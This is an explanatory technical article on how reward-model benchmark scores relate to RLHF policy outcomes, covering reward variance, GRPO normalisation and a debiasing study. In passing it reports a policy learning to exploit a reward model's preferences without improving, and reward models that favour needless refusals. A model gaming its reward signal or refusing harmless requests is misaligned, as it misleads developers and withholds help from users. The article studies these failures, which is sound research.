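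Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with β = 0.0325 and found the same gap, but did not establish its cause. In a separate experiment, reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. The reward models may therefore have partly rewarded Llama's style instead of better answers. The team advises developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, rather than use the finished model.

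Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE did not predict the PPO results well either. Their scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores.

The way Malik and colleagues chose their results may explain some of the flatness. They report the best intermediate version of each policy across several training settings. A careful developer would do the same, but this leaves out any damage that appeared later in a run. A reward model whose errors the policy learned to exploit later in training could look as good as one without those errors.

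### Seven reward models domain by domain

The paper gives correlations for individual domains only for best-of-N. For seven of the 17 PPO runs, however, domain scores appear in a separate table of training experiments with the same settings. All seven reward models started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Five learned from Ai2's Tulu preference data and two from a dataset by Skywork. (The separate table's column headings appear to be out of order, so the figures below follow another table that repeats some of the same rows.)

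| Data and passes over it (learning rate) | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, 1 (3 × 10⁻⁶) | 70.3 | 37.5 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu, 2 (1 × 10⁻⁶) | 70.9 | 41.2 | 60.7 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 48.8 | 60.1 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu, 3 (1 × 10⁻⁶) | 70.3 | 31.9 | 57.9 | 82.2 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 60.0 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
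| Tulu, 1 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | 65.7 | 35.6 | 59.6 | 75.3 | 57.4 | 40.3 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, 3 (2 × 10⁻⁵) | 57.3 | 31.2 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 | 31.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Skywork, 1 (3 × 10⁻⁶) | 62.9 | 41.9 | 61.2 | 91.1 | 82.6 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Skywork, 2 (3 × 10⁻⁶) | 62.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 57.5 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The two reward models trained on Skywork data had the highest averages because of their safety and focus scores, but they had lower factuality scores than most of the Tulu runs. They were also worse at best-of-N selection than all but one of the others. Across the seven models, the best-of-N result correlates at 0.90 with factuality and only 0.17 with the average. Seven related models are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the finding from all 113 that factuality was the most informative domain.

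The five models trained on Tulu data show no such pattern in their PPO results. The weakest of them scored 13 points lower than the first model in the table on factuality, 10 lower on maths, 14 lower on safety and 21 lower on Ties, but its policy averaged 60.2, compared with 59.5 for the first model's policy. A reward model can evidently be less accurate in most domains without lowering the policy's average. The paper gives no separate results for the nine tests, so the effect on each skill is unknown.

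### A similar result in 2024

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), does give some results by task. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons labelled by a language model, and the other on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five more datasets.

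| Reward model | RewardBench total | RewardBench reasoning | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | All tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 78.1 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
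| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The RewardBench totals differ by up to 19 points, while the policies' averages differ by only 1.2, almost exactly as in the later study. The reward model with the best total and reasoning scores produced the policy with the lowest average and GSM8K scores.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. The two 70-billion-parameter reward models were equally good at picking correct GSM8K answers. After PPO, the two policies had similar overall averages, 62.8 and 61.8, but the one trained with the UltraFeedback version scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K, and the one trained with the mixture scored 4.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

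Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three passes over the prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, while IFEval scores peaked halfway through the first pass and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of it. The same reward model would therefore look better or worse depending on the test and when training stopped.

Prompts had a similar effect in the earlier study by Ivison and colleagues. When they used GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse with maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because it could not accurately score answers to unfamiliar questions.

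### What the studies tested on safety

None of the seven best-of-N tests in the RewardBench 2 study measures safety. Malik and colleagues do not name the nine tests they used for PPO or report a safety result for it. Their study therefore did not test whether a high safety score on RewardBench 2 leads to a safer policy.

The safety domain also tests for only one kind of failure, which is preferring an answer that complies over one that declines. Every item has one answer that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%, compared with 66% on the original RewardBench. In one RewardBench 2 item, the correct answer declines to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun. A developer who wants the policy to answer such questions would count that refusal as an error.

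Ivison and colleagues did measure safety, and found little connection with the reward model's score. Their four reward models scored from 52.2% to 85.9% on RewardBench's safety section. Best-of-N selection with these models gave scores of 84.6 to 86.3 on XSTest, which penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The starting model scored 85.3. For PPO, they report policy safety with the two UltraFeedback reward models, which scored 52.2% and 63.7% on RewardBench safety. The trained policies scored 91.8 and 91.9 on a combination of XSTest and a test for toxic text, compared with 91.8 for the starting model.

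Reward models with poor safety scores thus did not make these policies less safe. This may be because the starting model was already fairly safe and the training prompts rarely called for a refusal, so the reward models' safety errors would have had few chances to do harm. The result may not hold for a policy trained on dangerous requests.

Training on preference data that favoured unsafe answers made the policy less safe. PPO with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes cut the policy's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4, and DPO on the same votes cut it to 67.3. When used as a reward model on RM-Bench, the same DPO model usually ranked harmful answers above refusals. The safety check and the policy's behaviour agreed here, but a DPO model is both reward model and policy, so this is not a prediction about a separate policy.

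### Surface cues in the answers

A reward model can also score high in a domain by using a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that reveal which answer is correct. They had a language model read unlabeled examples and propose simple patterns as short code snippets, such as a check for more than three bullet points. A program then tested each pattern on the answers and kept the patterns significantly associated with correct or incorrect answers in both the first sample and held-out data.

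The odds ratio measures the strength of a cue. A value of 10 means the odds of an answer being correct, or incorrect, are ten times higher when the cue is present.

| Domain | Significant cues | Example | Points to | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headings | Correct | 2.8 |
| Precise instructions | 0 | | | |
| Maths | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Correct | 22.7 |
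| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Correct | 161 |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Incorrect | 6.4 |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list of fewer than ten words | Correct | 4.4 |

The figure of 161 applies only to prompts about personal information. Apologetic words in general have an odds ratio of 25.5 in the safety domain, and 89% of the answers that contain them are correct. In Focus, 82% of answers over 300 words are incorrect. Together with the odds ratio for length, this implies that only about 42% of shorter answers are incorrect, so a reward model that simply scored shorter answers higher would do well in Focus.

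Safety and Focus are also among the domains where leading reward models score highest, while precise instructions, where the search found no cues, is the hardest. Shortcuts could explain part of this difference, but the tasks may also differ in difficulty. How Malik and colleagues built the domains probably matters too. For precise instructions, they took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, which removes many differences in style. For Focus, they had a model write the incorrect answers to altered versions of the prompt. For factuality, they found that reward models detected errors more easily when a language model had been told to insert them than when they arose naturally.

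Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on these cues. In their main experiments on text classifiers, they removed cues from the text and measured whether the prediction changed. Removing one cue with an odds ratio of 10 did not reliably change either classifier's predictions. The same kind of test would work here: removing apologies from the refusals, adding them to the harmful answers, and comparing the margins.

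Whether a refusal phrase is a shortcut is also debatable. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that words such as "excellent" legitimately identify a positive film review, and "I can't help with that" is likewise part of what makes an answer a refusal. But refusing is correct for every safety prompt in RewardBench 2, so a reward model can do well on those prompts by scoring refusals highly regardless of the request.

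## Experiments in which accurate reward models trained poor policies

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the highest-scoring reward model trained one of the weakest policies. Accuracy may predict training results so poorly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

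### Reward variance and the margin

Reward variance, the spread of a reward model's scores over one policy's answers to one prompt, is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. Expanding the square gives an equivalent form:

reward variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))², over answers y and y′ drawn independently from the policy.

The difference r(y) − r(y′) is a margin, except that neither answer is labeled as better. Squaring it removes the sign, so a wrongly ranked pair adds as much to the variance as a correctly ranked pair with the same gap. Variance therefore indicates how strongly the scores will move the policy, but accuracy is needed to tell whether they will move it in the right direction.

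A reward model can have wide margins on a benchmark's answers, which usually come from other language models, while its rewards vary little across the answers of the policy being trained.

### Why a low variance slows training

Policy optimisation changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty, that direction is

gradient = average of (r(y) − mean reward) · ∇log p(y), over answers y drawn from the policy,

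where ∇log p(y) is the change in parameters that makes answer y more likely. If every score is close to the mean, every term is close to zero and the policy barely moves. This alone would not rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. Razin and colleagues also show that when the variance is low, the gradient cannot grow quickly.

Their first theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount:

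time ≥ C · V^(−1/3).

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound holds for both the reward model's score and the true quality of the answers. Dividing every score gap by 1,000 divides V by a million, which makes the minimum time 100 times longer.

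The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. V is also an average over all the training prompts. The theorem does not show that a policy will improve slowly on a low-variance domain when it is also being trained on high-variance ones, because improvements (or damage) can carry over from one domain to another.

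A second theorem compares two reward models for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every answer to every prompt, so nothing learned on one prompt carries over to another. For any such starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve it through training, while some almost completely inaccurate one does so quickly. In this extreme construction, the inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and much lower scores, in the wrong order, to everything else. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently slow, since at almost any level of accuracy some improve a policy quickly and others don't.

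The theorems show that low reward variance is an obstacle, but not that high variance brings progress. *MMR1* (2025) shows that for REINFORCE, a simple form of policy optimisation, the expected improvement in reward on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This is the reward used for training, so it may rise without the policy getting better at the intended task.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

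To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, the 2024 RewardBench leader, as the ground truth in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own answers.

A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This scaling doesn't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, so the model is perfectly accurate by definition.

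| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

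The team first divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a reward variance of 0.630 means about 63% of the spread is between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM itself the figure is only 26%. The rest of its spread is between prompts, which gives the policy no information about which answer to prefer.

The team trained the policies with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so the training signal was the margin between the two scores.

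The shrunken ArmoRM raised the ground-truth score significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models even did better than ArmoRM itself, which the team used as the ground truth. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the ground-truth score levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

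After half a pass over the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in ground-truth score. Accuracy had a negative correlation with it, −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The experiment compared only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.98. The team built one of the six to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, which partly explains the negative correlations. In three repetitions with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation between variance and ground-truth improvement was only 0.26 to 0.41.

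Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that it did not change the pattern. They point out that it also amplifies the noise in the gradient. Adam, the optimiser they used, cancels much of any uniform rescaling because it adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. Razin and colleagues suggest instead training reward models to leave wider margins, as Llama 2's margin term did. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to safety, with a loss that increases the variance of a learned safety cost. It argues that this raises an upper limit on the gradient, which allows faster learning but does not guarantee it.

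### The same reward model with different policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models improves a policy faster can depend on the starting policy, even among policies with the same initial quality. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in ArmoRM's score, with the reward variance in brackets.

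| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the team | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 (0.528) | 0.278 (0.562) | 0.124 (0.323) |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 (0.405) | 0.280 (0.500) | 0.105 (0.261) |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 (0.544) | 0.320 (0.600) | 0.097 (0.299) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 (0.549) | 0.274 (0.644) | 0.101 (0.336) |

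Training with RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the best policy for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for the other. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the best policy only once.

Variance did not predict which reward models would work best either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies, and its own score rose the most when each policy was trained on it. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' answers correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models, and little of the gain appeared in ArmoRM's score. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance worked best.

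All four variances were much lower on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Its answers to a prompt are probably more alike. A variance measured on an early version of a policy may therefore not apply to a later one.

### Two domains with equal accuracy

In an invented example, a developer tests a reward model on ten maths prompts and ten prompts that call for a refusal. It ranks the two answers correctly for nine of the ten prompts in each domain. Its scores for the two answers always differ by 2 points in maths and by 0.1 points in the refusal domain. The policy starts out equally likely to write the better or the worse answer.

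| | Maths | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Mean margin | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Reward variance | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Better answers at the optimum, with β = 0.1 | 90% | 68% |
| Signal per answer: prompt mean subtracted | ±1 | ±0.05 |
| Signal per answer: also divided by the spread within the prompt | ±1 | ±1 |
| Signal per answer: divided by the spread over the mixed batch instead | ±1.41 | ±0.07 |

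Maths and refusals look equally sound by accuracy, but the margin column shows the problem with refusals before training. When the only normalization is subtracting the prompt mean, the signal for refusals is a twentieth of the signal for maths. A tabular policy without a KL penalty would therefore need 20 times as long to make the same progress on refusals. With the penalty, it would never match the progress on maths, because the optimum for refusals is only 68%.

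The shrunken ArmoRM was a real example of this case. It was perfectly accurate on both groups of prompts but gave almost no signal on one of them.

### How training algorithms rescale the margin

The last two rows of the table differ because training algorithms do not all pass the margin on to the policy unchanged. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one the signal

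(score − mean score for that prompt) / standard deviation of the scores for that prompt.

The division removes the scale of the scores separately for every prompt. With exactly two answers, only the sign of the margin remains. This may be why Razin and colleagues found no clear winner when they repeated the runs on their fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO. Judging by their settings, these runs also appear to have used two answers per prompt. The four gains ranged from 0.274 to 0.290, with standard deviations of up to 0.029 between runs, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer led.

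In the invented example, GRPO helps the refusal domain, where the rankings are mostly right but the margins are too small. Its drawback appears when all the sampled answers to a prompt are about equally good. Suppose four sound refusals score 0.049, 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052. The differences may reflect only wording, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, the signals range from −1.34 to +1.34, as large as those between right and wrong maths solutions.

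*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models this by adding random noise to each answer's true reward. An answer truly above the group's average gets a negative signal whenever the noise outweighs its lead. In a group of eight, that happens 14% of the time if the lead equals the standard deviation of the noise, and 46% of the time if the lead is a tenth of it. The frequent mistakes in the second case would be weak, but GRPO scales them up to full strength when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

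The effect of dividing by a group's standard deviation depends on the type of reward. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the standard deviation of a group containing both cannot be very small. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) puts the minimum at 0.24 for such groups with up to 16 answers. The maximum is 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about two. This fits *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of training a reasoning model, which found no significant difference between dividing within the prompt, dividing within a larger batch and not dividing at all.

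Graded scores have no such lower limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives both groups the same training signals. When the researchers replaced the division with a fixed multiplier, the reward rose faster and peaked higher.

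*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a worse outcome in a recommendation task, where the reward for a list depended on how many people had named its items. After the division, a match with one person out of 40 could count as much as a match with all 40, though the paper describes this amplification as a worst case. One run diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model, trained with a control on length, did not diverge.

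The alternative is to divide by the standard deviation over a batch that mixes many prompts. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it divides every answer in the batch by the same number, whereas GRPO's divisor varies from prompt to prompt. (With a KL penalty, the common divisor acts like a change in β.) A common divisor also keeps the proportions between domains the same. In the example, maths still has 20 times the signal of refusals, so a domain with small margins is still neglected.

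Some versions also subtract the batch mean instead of the prompt mean, as in the formula for batch-level normalisation in *Part I* (2025). If all maths answers score high and all refusals score low, even the worst maths answer can then get a positive signal. This averages out over many samples but adds noise in the meantime.

How a developer should interpret the margin column therefore depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm divides scores by their spread across the whole batch, or doesn't divide them at all, the relative size of the margins determines which domains the policy learns from. With GRPO, the more useful figure is each domain's margin relative to the random variation in scores between equally good answers.

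### Harmless and helpful ranking errors

Variance explains how an accurate reward model can fail. In April 2026 an overlapping team looked at the opposite case, in which an inaccurate one succeeds. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training:

- An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored answer still scores below the policy's average, because training makes such answers rarer anyway. It is also harmless if the policy almost never writes the answer.
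- An error can be helpful if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy writes often.
- An error is harmful if it gives a bad answer the highest score. It can also be harmful if it gives a common bad answer a middling score, because the policy may get stuck there.

Surprisingly, an error in the reward can help training. In a simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and three others −1. The policy initially gave the mediocre answer half the time and the best one 5% to 15% of the time. Training on the true rewards at first pushed the policy towards the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the researchers wrongly set the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

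A similar effect appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two rules in each answer, such as starting with a verb and following the alphabet from word to word. Giving half credit for satisfying one rule could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. When it earned credit only for satisfying both, it learned both rules, but in only half of the runs.

Shang and colleagues turned the first kind of harmless error into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. An item counts as correct if

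highest score among the rejected answers < max(score of the chosen answer, policy's average score on that prompt).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5, and the policy's own answers average 1.0. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will make both answers less likely. If the policy's answers averaged 0.3 instead, both measures would count an error.

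This leniency is risky in a safety domain. If the chosen answer is a refusal and scores below the policy's average, training will make refusals rarer, yet the item can still count as correct. Shang and colleagues' theory makes an exception for answers with the highest true reward, but the measure cannot include it because a benchmark records only which answer is better.

The team trained each of four policies with 13 reward models, using RLOO and UltraFeedback prompts, and measured the gain in ArmoRM's score. The rank correlations below are recalculated from the published results. The last column uses prompts from RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM's preferences as labels.

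| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the other two. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures are nearly identical for every reward model. It is a base model without instruction training, so its own answers probably score so low on average that few errors are discounted. With 13 reward models, even a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation of zero. Shang and colleagues call robust evaluation an open problem.

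The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of measure. For all four policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts was a worse predictor of training results than accuracy on the training prompts. For OLMo, the reward models that did best on the RewardBench 2 prompts tended to produce the worst policies.

The results of training with one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, varied widely with the policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in all four cases, since the test pairs were the same. It trained the best of the 13 OLMo policies, with a gain of 0.281, and the worst of the 13 Llama-3.2-3B policies, which still improved by 0.220. With Llama-3.2-1B, the score fell by 1.945, and a GPT model preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure either. It was 85.0%, the same as for a reward model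 that worked well, so neither measure can replace a short trial run with the actual policy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Low reward variance cannot explain why the policy collapsed when Lai and colleagues trained it with RRM-32B in R-Align. The reward was +1 if the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer and −1 if not, so the size of the margin did not affect it. The variance of this reward is 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of comparisons that the policy wins. It is 1 at q = 50% and falls to 0.19 at 95%. The reward also kept rising, so the policy was learning to write answers that RRM-32B preferred, even though they were not better.

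To judge the reward models' reasons, Gemini 3 Pro picked out the deciding factor in each reference explanation, such as a factual error, and checked whether the reward model had named it. From the results, Lai and colleagues calculated two figures:

spurious correctness = share of the correct verdicts whose reasons do not match

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with written comments from human annotators, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate and Qwen3-14B, whose policy had kept improving, was 74.1% accurate. Their spurious correctness was 59.0% and 40.0% respectively, which gives fidelity scores of 30.6% and 44.5%. Across the reward models in the study, the trained policies' average results correlated more strongly with the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 (0.947) than with accuracy (0.366). On RewardBench 2, the correlations were 0.924 and 0.382.

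A reward model's reasons for a verdict do not directly affect training, because the policy receives only the verdict. But they are evidence of how the reward model will judge new answers. A reward model that picks a good answer for its formatting will probably also reward that formatting in a bad answer, and the policy can learn this.

As with the PPE votes, much of the gap between the two correlations comes from RRM-32B. Without that model, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, using the human comments on HelpSteer3 and the labels alone on the other two benchmarks, so "matching reasons" partly means agreeing with Gemini. Human annotators checked Gemini's matching on 53 examples and mostly agreed with it (F1 of 0.90).

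The team then trained reward models by rewarding them only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on verdicts alone had raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and fidelity to 54.0%. Policies trained with the original reward model averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the verdict-only model and 61.7 for the model trained on both. The drop in fidelity after verdict-only training therefore did not visibly lower the policies' average.

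Better reasons helped in some domains but not in others. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's score on AIME 2025 fell by 3.4 points when the reward model was trained on reasons, compared with 9.3 points with verdicts alone. But on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the policy scored 26.9 with reasons, 30.3 with verdicts alone and 32.0 before training. Its overall average still rose to 59.7 with reasons.

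*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reached a similar conclusion in the same month. The researchers split human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured what share of them a model's own reasons recovered. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered only about half as many points. In one example, both correctly preferred the second of two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. In its reasons, o3 pointed out that the first set broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the second for its emoji and for a heading that claimed to respect the limit. When the researchers trained reward models on reasons as well as verdicts, those models also produced better policies, with a 7% improvement in creative writing on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark.

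When a reward model returns only a number, there are no stated reasons to inspect. The nearest equivalent to inspecting them is a test like RM-Bench, which checks whether the model's scores follow content or style.

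## A debiasing experiment in which the total held steady and one safety category collapsed

Correcting a bias in a reward model can damage a domain that nobody meant to change. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, found length bias in five high-quality reward models, despite years of work on removing it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (September 2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to make a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google, rely less on length and formatting. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, and the benchmark's total barely changed. But the reward model became much worse at one kind of safety prompt, harmless requests that look dangerous. When the choice was between a detailed answer and a plainer refusal, it preferred the answer only 52% of the time,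 down from 96% before the change.

### Reweighting the training pairs

The original reward model was trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public dataset. Wang and colleagues first removed 2,504 pairs whose two answers were identical after truncation, leaving 74,508. According to figures they cite, the chosen answer is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. A reward model can therefore lower its loss a little by scoring long answers higher, whatever they contain. The team kept all the remaining pairs but changed how much each one counted in the loss.

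They set the new weights in five steps:

1. Sample 400 slightly altered copies of the trained reward model that still fit the training data well.
2. Record each copy's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
3. Calculate how the loss on each training pair varies with the loss on each split. If copies with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
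4. Choose a desired change in the three losses and solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
5. Retrain the reward model from the same starting point with the new weights.

The experiment aimed to change the Easy, Normal and Hard losses in the proportions +2, −1 and −2. The Easy target is positive because length and formatting point to the right answer in Easy comparisons, so a reward model that stops using them should lose some accuracy there.

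The solution gives every pair a score s, and its weight is

weight = 1 + α · s,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. With the team's value of α = 250, a pair with s = 0.002 has a weight of 1.5, and a pair with s = −0.006 has a weight of −0.5. For negative weights, the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight without its minus sign. This happened to 5.3% of the pairs, or about 3,900.

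Swapping a pair is a rough substitute for giving it a negative weight. If the reward model ranks the original pair correctly by a margin of 3 points, training on the swapped pair changes the parameters about 20 times as much as the negative weight would.

Wang and Murfet introduced this method in *Patterning* (2026), where they used it to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit in a small language model. The Gemma experiment was its first use on a practical problem.

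### Rebuilding the total

The team trained the reward model five times with the original weights and five times with the new ones. The next table gives the mean accuracies before and after the change, in per cent. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Category | Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average change | Weight in total | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
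| Chat | 129 | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 | +4.0 | 25.0% | +1.01 |
| Code | 228 | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 | +0.4 | 25.0% | +0.10 |
| Maths | 529 | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 | +0.1 | 25.0% | +0.02 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 | −0.9 | 16.1% | −0.14 |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 | −15.6 | 8.9% | −1.39 |
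| Total | 1,327 | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | −0.4 | 100% | −0.40 |

The total weights the two safety categories by their numbers of prompts, so the harmless prompts make up 157/441 of the safety domain's 25%, or 8.9% of the total. Their average fall of 15.6 points therefore lowers the total by 1.4 points. Chat gained only 4.0 points on average, but it has 25% of the weight, so it raises the total by 1.0. The changes in the remaining categories roughly cancel out, which leaves a fall of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4.

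The 15.6-point fall in accuracy on the harmless prompts is an average of a 44.1-point fall on Easy, a 16.8-point fall on Normal and a 14.2-point rise on Hard. The reward model now tended to prefer the shorter or plainer response, so accuracy rose where the refusal was the more elaborate response and fell where the helpful answer was. The Easy comparisons for these prompts make up just 3% of the total, so even their fall from 96% to chance level hardly affects the total.

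Other ways of averaging would have made the fall only slightly more visible. The original RM-Bench paper gives equal weight to the two safety categories, which would have made the fall 0.9 instead of 0.4. A pooled average over all 1,327 prompts would have fallen by 1.5. The worst-domain score would have been misleading, because it would have risen from 51.4% to 51.8%, the averages for code, which was the weakest category both before and after. A developer has to compare each category with its own earlier score to catch this failure.

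A second benchmark, RewardBench 2, did not expose the problem either. Its average fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, which looks like a small loss in exchange for the gain on Hard comparisons. Its safety prompts all call for a refusal, so it cannot detect a reward model that has started to favour needless refusals.

A gentler version of the intervention did even better on the totals. In a single run with different targets and α = 100, the RM-Bench total rose by about one point and the RewardBench 2 average by 0.2, but Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by 24.9 points.

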